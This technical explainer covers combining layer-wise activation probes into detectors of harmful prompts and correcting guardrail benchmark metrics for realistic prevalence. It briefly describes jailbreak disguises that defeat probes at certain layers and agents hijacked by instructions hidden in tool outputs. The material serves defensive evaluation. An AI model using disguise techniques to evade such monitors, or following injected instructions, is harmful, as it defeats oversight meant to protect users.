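A language model passes each prompt through dozens of layers and produces a new vector of activations after each one, but a probe usually reads only one of these vectors. A developer can sometimes get a better detector from the activations the model already computes by scoring the prompt at every layer and combining the scores. Each layer's score can come from a probe trained on that layer or from how close the prompt's activations are to those of known harmful prompts. The combined score can be much better or much worse than the best single layer's score, depending on which layers are included and how their scores are combined.

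### Why layers differ

Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives and passes the sum on, so neighbouring layers hold similar information and distant ones can differ. Roughly, early layers represent words, middle layers represent meaning, and the last layers prepare the prediction of the next token.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, trained a separate probe at each layer of several models, then added phrases meant to disguise harmful prompts. When a line at the start declared the content fictional, probes on the early layers of Qwen3-4B still detected the prompts well, but probes on the last layers mostly missed them. In two other models, phrases added at the end of the prompt mainly disrupted the middle layers. Layers with different weaknesses are worth combining because one can detect prompts that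 another misses.

Studies differ on which layers are best. Liu and colleagues favour those about 50% to 70% of the way through the model. Hua, Li and colleagues (2025) also prefer middle layers in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, which covers models that read images as well as text. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Alert* that benign, harmful and disguised harmful prompts differed most at the third and fourth layers. However, they measured how far apart the distributions of activations were, not how well a simple classifier can separate them.

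The best layer also depends on the model. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted harm scores at every layer of 12 small models from four families. In three families, the scores had an AUROC above 0.92 from the early layers onward. In the Qwen2.5 models, which have 24 layers, AUROC fell below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20 and recovered only near the end. A developer who copied a middle layer from a study of another model would have chosen one of the worst layers in Qwen2.5.

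### From many scores to one threshold

The order of work matters because each step depends on the one before it:

1. Fix the direction of each layer's score on the training data, so that a higher score always means more likely harmful.
2. Standardise each score using benign calibration prompts.
3. Combine the standardised scores by a rule chosen beforehand.
4. Set one threshold on the combined score.

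If s is a layer's raw score for a prompt, the standardised score is

z = d · (s − m) / σ

where d is +1 or −1 according to the direction found in training, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of d·s on benign calibration prompts, with m multiplied by d to return it to the raw scale. Benign prompts then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at every layer.

Without standardisation, the layer with the widest spread dominates the sum. Suppose benign scores have a standard deviation of 1 at layer 5 and 20 at layer 30. Harmful prompts score 2 standard deviations higher than benign ones at layer 5 but only half a standard deviation higher at layer 30. If the noise in the two layers is independent, the sum of the raw scores separates the classes by 12/√401, or 0.6 standard deviations. The sum of the standardised scores separates them by 2.5/√2, or 1.77. This is still less than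 the 2 standard deviations from layer 5 alone, so adding a weak layer can reduce the separation even after standardising.

Separately trained probes can also have different zero points. Suppose benign prompts average −4 on one probe and −1 on another. Recentring both averages to 0 shifts every prompt's mean score by the same amount, so it does not change how the mean ranks prompts. Recentring does matter if the rule takes the higher of the two scores, because without it the second probe would supply most of the maxima. It also matters if the developer uses a fixed threshold, such as 0, instead of calibrating one.

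The FPR guarantees discussed earlier hold only if the score is fixed before calibration. An operator who needs such a guarantee should compute the means and standard deviations on one part of the benign calibration split and set the threshold on the other. Setting the threshold takes as many benign prompts for the combined score as for any single score.

Evaluators have to compute AUPRC from the combined score as well. Averaging the AUPRCs of the layers gives a different number, as four prompts are enough to show:

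| Prompt | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Benign | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Benign | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Average precision | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Each layer ranks one benign prompt above both harmful ones, so its average precision is (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58. The misranked benign prompt is different in each layer, and the averaged score ranks both harmful prompts above both benign ones.

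The difference can also go the other way. Suppose one layer gives the same prompts scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which is a perfect ranking, and another gives them 1, 0, 5 and 6. The average precisions are 1 and 0.42, with a mean of 0.71. But the averaged score ranks both benign prompts first, so its average precision is 0.42.

### Rules for combining layers

In the next table, z₁ to z_L are a prompt's standardised scores at L layers.

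| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Best single layer | The score of one layer, chosen on validation data |
| Mean | (z₁ + … + z_L) / L |
| Mean over selected layers | The sum of k chosen scores, divided by k |
| Maximum | The largest of z₁ to z_L |
| Area across layers | (z₁ + z₂)/2 + (z₂ + z₃)/2 + … + (z_L₋₁ + z_L)/2 |
| Learned weights | w₁z₁ + … + w_L·z_L, with weights fitted to labelled prompts |
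| Anomaly detection | How unusual the list (z₁, …, z_L) is among those of benign prompts |

Averaging helps when layers share the signal but not the noise. Let δ be the average separation of k layers, meaning the gap between the mean harmful and mean benign scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both classes and every pair of layers has a noise correlation of ρ, the mean of the k scores has a separation of

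δ / √((1 + (k − 1)·ρ) / k)

in units of its own standard deviation.

In a hypothetical model with 32 layers, eight layers each separate harmful from benign prompts by 2 standard deviations, as detector A does, and the other 24 carry no information about harm. The average gap over all layers is 8 × 2/32 = 0.5. If the noise correlation between layers is 0.5, the standard deviation of the mean is √(16.5/32) = 0.718, so the separation is 0.5/0.718 = 0.70. Averaging only the eight informative layers gives a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of √(4.5/8) = 0.75, so the separation is 2/0.75 = 2.67.

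| Combined score | Separation | AUROC | AUPRC at 1% prevalence | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 37% |
| Mean of all 32 layers | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 5% |
| Mean of the 8 informative layers | 2.67 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 63% |
| Mean of all 32, independent noise | 2.83 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 69% |

Averaging all 32 layers destroys most of the signal in the second row but beats any single layer in the last. The scores in the two rows differ only in their noise. Averaging 32 scores mostly cancels noise that is independent across layers. If the noise is correlated, it remains after averaging, while the 24 uninformative layers still dilute the signal. Neighbouring layers share most of their input, so their noise is unlikely to be independent in a real model. A developer can measure the correlation on benign prompts before deciding how many layers to average.

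The area across layers is almost the same as the mean. Adding up the trapezoids gives the sum of all the scores minus half the first and half the last, so only the two end layers count less. The other layers' weights also differ if the developer selects unevenly spaced layers and uses the layer number as the horizontal axis. For Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues selected layers 3, 4, 9, 12, 19, 24 and 31. An area over these layers would give layer 24 a weight of 6 and layer 3 a weight of 0.5, although nothing about their accuracy justifies the difference.

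### When any layer can raise the alarm

Some systems flag a prompt if any layer's score reaches that layer's own threshold. If each of 32 independent layers has an FPR of 1%, the chance that at least one flags a benign prompt is

1 − 0.99³² = 27.5%

With a noise correlation of 0.5 and normally distributed scores, the whole detector's FPR is still about 14%, so setting a threshold separately for each layer doesn't control it.

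Setting one threshold on the maximum of the standardised scores solves this problem. With 32 independent layers, an overall FPR of 1% requires a threshold of 3.42, at which each layer alone has an FPR of 0.03%. In the example with eight informative layers, the maximum catches 48% of harmful prompts, compared with 69% for the mean of all layers. With a noise correlation of 0.5, the maximum catches about 35%, slightly less than the best single layer and far less than the 63% for the mean of the eight informative layers.

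The maximum does better than the mean when an attack shows up in very few layers. Suppose the layers are independent and a harmful prompt raises the score at one of 32 layers by 4 standard deviations, leaving the others unchanged. At an FPR of 1%, the maximum detects 72% of these prompts and the mean detects 5%, because the mean rises by only 4/32 of a single layer's standard deviation.

The maximum is also more sensitive than the mean to unusually high benign scores at a single layer. Suppose 0.5% of benign prompts score 6 at one layer, perhaps because they contain unusual symbols. With a threshold of 3.42 on the maximum, the detector flags all of them, which is half of the false alarms allowed at a 1% false-positive rate. In the mean of eight layers, a score of 6 at one layer adds 0.75. Standardising each layer's mean and spread does not remove the problem, because two layers can have the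 same standard deviation but very different tails.

### Learned weights

A developer with labelled prompts can fit the weights, for example with a logistic regression on the per-layer scores. The regression should use scores for prompts that the probes were not trained on, because otherwise it would give the most weight to the layers whose probes memorised the most.

Fitted weights can do better than selecting layers and averaging them. In the 32-layer example with correlated noise, the 24 uninformative layers share noise with the 8 informative ones, so subtracting the mean of the uninformative layers from the mean of the informative ones cancels most of it. The standard deviation of the difference is √(0.5625 + 0.5208 − 2 × 0.5) = 0.289, and the separation rises from 2.67 to 6.93. The best possible weights give 6.96.

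This gain depends on the noise staying the same. If a change in traffic lowers the scores of benign prompts by 0.5 at the 24 uninformative layers, their combined score rises by 0.5/0.289, or 1.7 standard deviations, and the FPR goes from 1% to 28%. If detector A's benign scores rose by 0.5, its FPR would go from 1% to only 3.4%. Requiring the weights to be zero or positive prevents this kind of failure but gives up most of the gain in this example.

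Instead of combining per-layer scores, a developer can also train one classifier on the activations of several layers joined end to end. The classifier can then use combinations of coordinates that no single-layer score captures, but it has far more parameters to learn. Five layers with 4,096 coordinates each give 20,480 inputs, compared with five for a regression on five scores.

### Anomaly detection on the list of scores

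The remaining rule treats a prompt's scores at all layers as a single point and checks whether it lies among the points for benign prompts. One measure of this is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between layers. Suppose benign scores at two layers have a correlation of 0.9. A prompt that scores 1.5 at one layer and −1.5 at the other has a mean of 0, so averaging would not flag it. Its Mahalanobis distance is 6.7, because benign prompts almost never score high at one of these layers and low at the other. A prompt that scores 1.5 at both has a distance of 1.5.

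Darrin and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, tested this approach on out-of-distribution text, using BERT and similar models and about 180 pairings of a training dataset with a different one. At each layer, they scored how far a text lay from the training examples. They then fitted an anomaly detector to the training examples' lists of layer scores, so they needed no out-of-distribution examples.

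They compared three ways of scoring a layer: the Mahalanobis distance, a score based on cosine similarity to the most similar training example, and integrated rank-weighted (IRW) depth, a rank-based measure of how central a point is. The table gives the average AUROC and, after the slash, the FPR at 95% TPR. The last two columns give results for anomaly detectors applied to the list of layer scores. An isolation forest scores a point by how few random splits separate it from the rest.

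| Score at each layer | Last layer only | Mean of layers | Isolation forest | IRW depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 / 25% | 0.74 / 59% | 0.94 / 19% | 0.81 / 44% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 / 22% | 0.93 / 25% | 0.94 / 12% | 0.99 / 2% |
| IRW depth | 0.66 / 79% | 0.84 / 47% | 0.89 / 34% | 0.82 / 43% |

Averaging the layers' scores did much worse than using the last layer alone for one score and much better for another. An isolation forest beat the last layer for all three scores. The best pairing, IRW depth applied to cosine scores, beat an "oracle" that used the best single layer for each test. But IRW depth did worse than the last layer when applied to Mahalanobis distances, so the best pairing's 0.99 partly reflects picking the best of many combinations after seeing the results.

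These results may not carry over to harmful prompts, because an anomaly detector can also flag harmless prompts that are unusual. Hua and colleagues found that detectors trained only on benign inputs tend to flag new kinds of benign input. The Mahalanobis distance also ignores direction, so a prompt that scores −3 at every layer gets the same distance as one that scores 3. A developer who has harmful training examples would lose information by discarding them.

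### Latent Guard's average

Latent Guard uses the mean over all layers. With L layers and the embedding (the vector before the first layer) counted as layer 0, Mishra and colleagues write the score as

score = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻)], summed over layers 0 to L

where h is the prompt's activation vector at a layer, μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average vectors for harmful and harmless training examples there, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The published version flags a prompt if the score is at least 0. Cosines all lie between −1 and 1, so no layer can dominate through sheer size, but their spread can still differ between layers.

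Mishra and colleagues also tried a version that rescales each coordinate of the activations to a common spread and leaves out the first quarter of the layers. They compared both versions with single-layer probes, using cross-validation on the training data to choose the layer. All four detectors were trained on 2,000 examples per class and read the last token of the user's request. The last column shows the share of harmful prompts each detector caught when its FPR matched that of the model's refusals.

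| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, all layers | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Latent Guard, rescaled, later layers | 0.70 | 30.1% |
| Linear probe, one layer | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network, one layer | 0.81 | 36.0% |

Leaving out early layers may have helped, but the second version also rescaled the activations, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. A well-chosen single layer beat both averages. The linear probe has a much higher AUROC than the second version but catches only 1.4 percentage points more of the harmful prompts at this FPR, so an evaluator who looked only at AUROC would overestimate the difference at this FPR.

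They also computed the Latent Guard score one layer at a time at the last token before the reply, where the average over all layers caught more harmful prompts than the models' refusals did. Layers in the first 40% of the model gave no gain over the refusals. The gain began at the depth where the score also started to follow each model's decision to refuse. Dropping the early layers at this position would therefore remove the part of the score that depends least on that decision, which may matter to a developer who wants the monitor to catch harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse.

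### Selecting layers that differ

Liu and colleagues built their detector, Sentinel, by training a classifier on the joined activations of selected layers. They first kept the layers whose probes had a high enough AUROC. They then recorded how each of these layers responded to a set of disguises, such as role-play or a claim that the content is artistic. Starting from the layer with the highest AUROC, they added a layer only if its responses were not too similar to those of any layer already selected. This left five to eight layers per model.

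The selection procedure makes sense because averaging near-duplicate scores does little to reduce noise. Accuracy also seems to depend only modestly on which layers are chosen. Replacing the chosen layers with a less suitable group lowered it from 93.2% to 90.3%.

The published results don't show that Sentinel would work at a low FPR on varied traffic. It was trained on 1,000 descriptions of explicit images as harmful examples and 1,000 cheerful sentences about home life as benign ones. On a broader collection called "Labelled", which includes tweets and other short texts, it caught only 5% to 26% of harmful examples at 1% FPR, depending on the language model. Its accuracy there was about 84%, but a detector that flagged everything would have matched that, because the published precision and recall imply that about 84% of the examples were harmful. They also imply that Sentinel flagged 91%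 to 100% of the benign examples.

This also affects the comparison with HiddenDetect, a detector that monitors refusal-related directions in a model's activations. On "Labelled", HiddenDetect had an accuracy of 73.9% and Sentinel 84.3%, but flagging every prompt would be at least as accurate as either. On a collection of jailbreak prompts, their accuracies were 66.7% and 91.2%. If every prompt in that collection is harmful, as its description suggests, accuracy is the share of prompts flagged and doesn't measure false alarms.

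Sentinel did much better on three collections of prompts for image generators, where it raised no false alarms and usually caught about 90% of harmful prompts. For several models, however, the AUROC on these collections is exactly (1 + TPR)/2, the value for yes/no verdicts with no false alarms, so it was probably computed from verdicts instead of scores. The benchmark tables compare Sentinel with other detectors but not with its own best layer, so they don't show how much the fusion added.

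### Contrastive scores at one layer

Hua and colleagues instead put their effort into choosing one layer well. They used pairs of benign and malicious prompts with nearly the same wording, so that differences in topic could not make a layer look good. They ranked layers by three measures of separation:

- the width of the gap that a linear classifier could place between the classes
- how tightly each class clustered
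- the distance between the class centres compared with the spread within each class

At the chosen layer, a small neural network compresses the activations to 256 numbers, and the score compares distances to known examples:

score = distance to nearest benign cluster − distance to nearest malicious cluster

A second version uses the distance to the 50th nearest benign example minus the distance to the 50th nearest malicious one. A harmless prompt of a new kind is far from both groups, so the two distances largely cancel. Hua and colleagues did not combine layers, but this score would suit combining them because a higher value is defined in advance as more suspicious. They set the threshold on held-out training data to maximise a mix of balanced accuracy and F1, so a guardrail for rare harm would need a stricter threshold.

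In a preliminary test on the vision-language model LLaVA, Hua and colleagues measured only the distance from benign examples at layer 16, without the comparison with malicious ones. This single-layer detector had an AUROC of 0.994, while HiddenDetect had 0.805. On FigStep, a collection of attacks that put text into images, the single-layer detector had an AUROC of 0.996 and HiddenDetect only 0.577. The test favoured the single-layer detector because its benign training and test examples came from the same dataset and the attacks came from others, so it could score well by recognising that dataset. They present the test partly as evidence that this way of evaluating detectors is too easy.

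### Choosing layers and signs on the evaluation data

An evaluator who tests every layer of a 32-layer model has 32 chances to find a good score by luck. Suppose all the layers are useless and independent, and the evaluation set has 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. Each layer's true AUROC is then 0.5, and its measured AUROC varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.041. The next table shows what the evaluator would report on average after making different choices on the evaluation set.

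| Choice made on the evaluation set | Average reported AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Reverse one layer's score if its AUROC is below 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Report the best of 32 layers | 0.58 |
| Report the best of 32 layers after reversing where needed | 0.60 |
| Reverse each layer where needed, then average all 32 | 0.67 |

The last choice inflates the result most because every layer adds a small chance gap in the same direction, while the noise around those gaps cancels. If the noise had a correlation of 0.5 between layers, the third figure would fall to about 0.56, since there would be fewer independent chances for a gap to arise. Results at a low FPR are also inflated. The best of the 32 useless layers would appear to catch about 7% of harmful prompts with no more than one false alarm in 100, although each really catches 1% at an FPR of 1%.

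Llorente-Saguer avoided the first of these problems by not choosing the layer on evaluation data. Each direction was fitted on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, the layer was chosen using another 50 of each, and separate prompts were used for evaluation. The evaluation set had 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts, including three collections not used for fitting. Llorente-Saguer also removed final punctuation, because every harmful prompt in the collection used for fitting ended in a full stop and almost none of the ordinary benign instructions did. Before this correction, a classifier that checked only for punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99.

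For scores fitted without labels, however, the study reversed the sign whenever the AUROC on the evaluation set was below 0.5. It reports the result as "effective AUROC", the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. One baseline was a random direction in activation space. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so its expected AUROC is 0.5 if the sign is chosen without using the labels. Its effective AUROC averaged 0.64 over the 12 models and ranged from 0.54 to 0.74.

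Sampling luck explains little of this, because with so many prompts it would raise the average only to about 0.51. The harmful and benign collections differ along most directions, but choosing a direction at random doesn't establish which side is harmful. A developer who deployed the direction with an effective AUROC of 0.74 without checking its sign could get an actual AUROC of 0.26. Effective AUROC can show that activations contain a difference between two collections, but it doesn't describe a usable detector unless the sign comes from other data. The supervised directions in the study get their sign from the fitting data, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

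The results look weaker on the study's second metric, TPR at 1% FPR. The random directions caught between 1% and 8% of harmful prompts. Among the supervised methods, the difference between the mean harmful and benign activations had an average AUROC of 0.975 and caught 70.6%. A direction optimised for AUROC raised the average AUROC by only 0.007, to 0.982, but caught 79.7% of harmful prompts, about 9 percentage points more.

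Detection also depends on which token positions the developer reads activations from. Llorente-Saguer's main analysis took the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens of the bare prompt. On four instruction-following models, Llorente-Saguer also read the last token of the prompt in its chat template and reselected the layer for that position. The average TPR at 1% FPR rose from 81% to 91%, while AUROC rose only from 0.984 to 0.993. Comparing layers can therefore give different results at different token positions, and a developer who tries several positions also has to choose among them on validation data.

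A validation set of 50 benign prompts is enough to rule out bad layers by AUROC, but far too small to choose a layer or a combination rule at 1% FPR.

### Which rule to use

Averaging the scores from layers that did well on validation data is a sensible first choice for AUPRC at a realistic prevalence. It improves the ranking of harmful prompts that several layers detect, and it has no weights to overfit. Learned weights are worth trying with enough labelled prompts to fit them and to check the result on a different kind of traffic. Averaging all layers is safe only if most of them are informative or their noise is nearly independent.

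At a low FPR, the mean over selected layers is usually safer because a single odd score is less likely to raise an alarm. The maximum is a reasonable alternative if validation shows attacks that only one or two layers detect, provided the operator calibrates the maximum itself. A developer can compare both rules with the best single layer at the intended FPR, since a combination that doesn't beat that layer only adds complexity.

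These recommendations rest mostly on calculations with normal distributions. Darrin and colleagues compared the widest range of rules, but they tested out-of-distribution text and used a TPR of 95% rather than a low FPR. Mishra and colleagues tested harmful prompts at a median FPR of 4.5%, but they compared only two versions of one average against single-layer probes. None of these studies compares the mean, the maximum, learned weights and anomaly detection on the same harmful prompts at an FPR of 1% or less, or by AUPRC at a prevalence near 1%.

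## Reading published results for real traffic

Guardrail papers usually report precision, recall or F1 on benchmarks where between an eighth and two thirds of the prompts are harmful. An operator whose traffic contains one harmful prompt in a hundred, or in a thousand, can't assume these figures will hold for that traffic. Precision is easy to convert to another prevalence if the paper gives the share of harmful prompts in its test set, but F1 or AUPRC alone doesn't contain enough information for the conversion.

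### Recovering the false-positive rate

Many papers give precision P and recall R but no FPR. If the test set has prevalence π, solving the precision formula for the FPR gives

FPR = R · (1 − P)/P · π/(1 − π)

Suppose a paper reports a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.90 on a balanced test set. Because the set has equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, the false-positive rate is 0.90 × 0.05/0.95, or 4.7%. If 0.5% of real prompts are harmful, a million prompts include 5,000 harmful ones. The detector catches 4,500 of them and also flags about 47,100 benign prompts, so its precision is about 9%.

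An operator can calculate the new precision without knowing the recall. On the balanced set, the odds that a flag is correct are 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. At 0.5% prevalence, the odds that a prompt is harmful are 199 times lower than on the balanced set, so the odds that a flag is correct fall to 19 to 199, which again gives a precision of 9%.

Rounding matters when precision is high. A published precision of 0.99 could be anywhere from 0.985 to 0.995. With a recall of 0.90 on a balanced set, the FPR is then between 0.45% and 1.4%, and precision at 0.5% prevalence is between 25% and 50%. A paper that prints the counts of true and false positives avoids this problem.

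The formula can also reveal a mismatch between a result and a test set. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna. An automatic filter picked out prompts that were very unlikely to be toxic, and the researchers labelled the rest by hand. They say they scored detectors on the hand-labelled part of the test half. According to *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), that part has 2,853 prompts, 362 of them toxic.

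HateBERT, one of the detectors, has a published precision of 6.3% and a recall of 77.3%. Those figures would require it to flag about 4,440 prompts on that set, which is more than the set contains, and the formula gives an impossible FPR of 167%. The figures fit the whole test half of 5,083 prompts, with an FPR of about 88%, so they probably come from that half or from an earlier release.

### What F1 and AUPRC leave out

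Many pairs of precision and recall give the same F1. On a balanced set, an F1 of 0.80 could mean a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.69, with an FPR of 3.6%, or a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.93, with an FPR of 40%. At 0.5% prevalence, precision would be 9% in the first case and 1% in the second. If the paper also gives recall (R), the reader can calculate precision as F1·R/(2R − F1), then use the test set's prevalence to find the FPR and estimate precision on real traffic.

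A reader can't convert an AUPRC alone to a different prevalence either. Detectors A and B have the same AUPRC at a prevalence of 5% but different ones at 1%. Reweighting requires the scores or the full curve, which usually only the developers have.

### How much of each benchmark is harmful

Four collections of prompts appear in many papers on harmful-prompt detection. The table uses Rao and colleagues' counts. Its last column gives the F1 of a detector that flags every prompt, 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of prompts that are harmful.

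| Benchmark | Harmful | Benign | Harmful share | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, hand-labelled test part | 362 | 2,491 | 12.7% | 0.23 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 522 | 1,158 | 31.1% | 0.47 |
| WildGuardTest | 810 | 946 | 46.1% | 0.63 |
| AegisSafetyTest, prompts only | 233 | 126 | 64.9% | 0.79 |

Even these shares depend on choices about labels and filtering. Lin and colleagues found that 7.1% of all ToxicChat prompts were toxic, including the prompts that the filter removed from hand-labelling. For WildGuardTest, a breakdown by category in Rao and colleagues' own paper adds up to 754 harmful prompts out of 1,699, or 44.4%.

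The full Aegis test set, which also contains dialogues, has 1,199 items. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) reports 639 as unsafe, 412 as safe and 148 as "Needs Caution", a label for ambiguous cases. The harmful share is 66% if the ambiguous items count as harmful and 53% if they count as safe.

### Comparisons that the shares spoil

A detector can look worse on the benchmark where it does better because prevalence differs between benchmarks. Chegini and colleagues published the TPR and FPR of their fine-tuned safety classifier on all four benchmarks, run with reasoning at a threshold of 0.5. The other columns are calculated from those rates and the shares above.

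| Benchmark | TPR | FPR | Precision | F1 | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 88.4% | 6.7% | 66% | 0.75 | 12% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 95.2% | 24.8% | 63% | 0.76 | 4% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.3% | 7.9% | 91% | 0.89 | 10% |
| AegisSafetyTest | 86.6% | 11.0% | 94% | 0.90 | 7% |

The classifier catches a larger share of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat than in AegisSafetyTest and flags a smaller share of the benign ones. Its F1 is still lower on ToxicChat (0.75) than on AegisSafetyTest (0.90), entirely because harmful prompts make up a much smaller share of ToxicChat.

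AUPRCs from different benchmarks have the same problem. Ghosh and colleagues report AUPRCs for Llama Guard of 0.664 on ToxicChat, 0.845 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.930 on their own test set. All five detectors with an AUPRC on each set follow this order, which is also the order of the sets by share of harmful examples. Some sets may also be harder than others, but we can't tell from the AUPRCs how much of the difference comes from difficulty. It is still fair to compare two detectors on the same set, though their order could change at a lower prevalence.

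Averaging F1 over benchmarks makes the result still harder to interpret. Rao and colleagues average it over ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, AegisSafetyTest and two collections that contain only harmful prompts, where false alarms are impossible. Their guard model, WildGuard, averages 86.1%, Llama Guard 74.4% and OpenAI's moderation service 41.8%. The dummy classifier that flags every prompt would average 69.7%, well above OpenAI's service and not far below Llama Guard.

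*GuardReasoner* (2025) adds WildGuardTest and weights each benchmark by its number of prompts, so ToxicChat counts for about 41% of the average. The smallest GuardReasoner model would have a simple average of 85.4% over the five benchmarks that Rao and colleagues used, close to WildGuard's 86.1%. Its weighted average is 77.7%, which makes it look much worse than WildGuard.

### The choice of benign prompts

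Converting precision, like reweighting AUPRC, works only if the benign test prompts resemble benign traffic. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) gives the share of benign prompts that several guard models flag on different collections, including the hard-negative sets XSTest and OR-Bench:

| Source of benign prompts | Flagged by WildGuard | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 1.2% | 2.8% |
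| ToxicChat | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 30.8% | 9.3% |
| OR-Bench | 75.4% | 18.7% |

WildGuard catches 90.9% of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat. If it caught the same share in traffic where 1% of prompts are harmful, its precision would be 43% if the benign prompts resembled those in XSTest, 12% if they resembled those in ToxicChat and 1% if they resembled those in OR-Bench.

A low FPR on one hard-negative set doesn't show that a detector handles hard negatives in general. Rao and colleagues modelled some of WildGuard's benign training prompts on the categories in XSTest, which may explain why WildGuard does so well on XSTest. Some false alarms occur because the dataset and the detector follow different policies. OpenAI's dataset labels eight kinds of content, such as hate and self-harm, while WildGuard was built to detect fraud and privacy violations as well. A request for help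 with fraud could count as benign in the dataset but harmful under WildGuard's policy.

### A measured case: hijacked agents

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured how much prevalence and the mix of benign examples affect precision on a related task. AI agents carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services, and an attacker can redirect an agent by hiding instructions in a tool's output. The study tested detectors that look for signs of such hijacking in the record of an agent's tool calls.

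In an audit of eleven earlier evaluations, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in test sets that contained both classes. None of the evaluations varied this share, and only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some work.

They then trained their own detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic collection of agent sessions. One was a logistic regression that used the tools an agent called and ten features of its behaviour, such as the number of calls. They set its threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. The test set had 831 attacked sessions, 600 benign ones and 225 hard negatives.

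The detector had an AUROC of 0.879, a TPR of 77.1% and an FPR of 19.2%. On the test set, where half the sessions were attacks, this gives a precision of 80%. Precision would fall to 7.6% at an attack rate of 2%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and to 0.4% at an attack rate of 0.1%.

The threshold flagged 11.8% of the benign sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, precision is therefore 11.7% if all the negatives are ordinary benign sessions and 3.9% if all are hard negatives, a threefold difference. Prevalence has a larger effect over the range of attack rates that Abbasi and colleagues consider. With the mix of negatives unchanged, precision falls about eightfold, from 31% to 4%, as the attack rate drops from 10% to 1%. Their conclusion that precision depends as much on the mix as on prevalence is therefore too strong for that range.

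The percentages apply to these detectors and to synthetic sessions, so they don't predict how a prompt guardrail would perform. But an evaluator can split any detector's FPR by type of benign example in the same way.

### How common are harmful prompts?

Published estimates of prevalence differ by a factor of several hundred. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found self-harm in 0.04% of prompts sampled from OpenAI's users and threatening hate in 0.017%. At least 0.23% of prompts were harmful in the chat logs that Chu and colleagues screened, compared with 7.1% in the Vicuna demo. In *WildChat* (2024), at least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46% of users' messages.

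OpenAI's figures are each for a single category, while ToxicChat's covers toxicity of any kind. Of the WildChat messages that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged, 88.51% were sexual, so an operator who allows erotic fiction would get a much lower prevalence from the same logs.

WildChat's figure is also a flag rate, which includes false alarms. As with the judges in the discussion of Youden's index, the flag rate is FPR + J·π, so

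π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a classifier with a TPR of 60% flags 2.5% of traffic. The prevalence of harmful prompts is 0.86% if the FPR is 2.0%, but only 0.17% if the FPR is 2.4%. Few evaluators know the FPR on live traffic precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

Labelling a random sample by hand avoids this problem but takes many prompts. If reviewers find 20 harmful prompts among 10,000, the 95% interval for prevalence is 0.12% to 0.31%. Once a guardrail is running, the operator can measure precision without knowing the prevalence by reading a random sample of the prompts it flags.

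Before deployment, it is better to report precision over a range of prevalences than at a single one. The next table shows this precision for the detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 4.7%, and for detector B at a threshold of 3 (TPR 30.9%, FPR 0.13%).

| Prevalence | Precision at 90% TPR, 4.7% FPR | Precision of B at threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 96% |
| 1% | 16% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 19% |
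| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

A useful single figure is the prevalence at which half the flags are correct, FPR/(TPR + FPR). This prevalence is 5% for the detector with the higher TPR and 0.44% for B. An operator may not know whether prevalence is 0.1% or 1%, but can often be confident that it is below 5%.

### A model results table

The table below shows what a paper could report for detector B. The AUPRCs are B's, but the counts are invented to fit B with a target FPR of 1%. The ranges are 95% intervals, computed with the threshold held fixed.

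| Entry | Result | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Test composition | 1,000 harmful prompts and 20,000 benign ones from ordinary traffic | Comparing precision, F1 or AUPRC with results from a set that has a different harmful share |
| AUPRC at stated prevalences | 0.54 at 5%, 0.39 at 1%, 0.24 at 0.1% | Choosing a detector by its ranking on a balanced benchmark |
| Threshold rule and data | Flag scores above the 100th highest of 10,000 separate benign prompts | Setting the threshold on the test prompts |
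| Realised FPR | 208 of 20,000, or 1.04% (0.90% to 1.19%) | Reporting the target FPR as if it were a measurement |
| Realised TPR | 441 of 1,000, or 44.1% (41.0% to 47.2%) | Treating a small difference between detectors as real |
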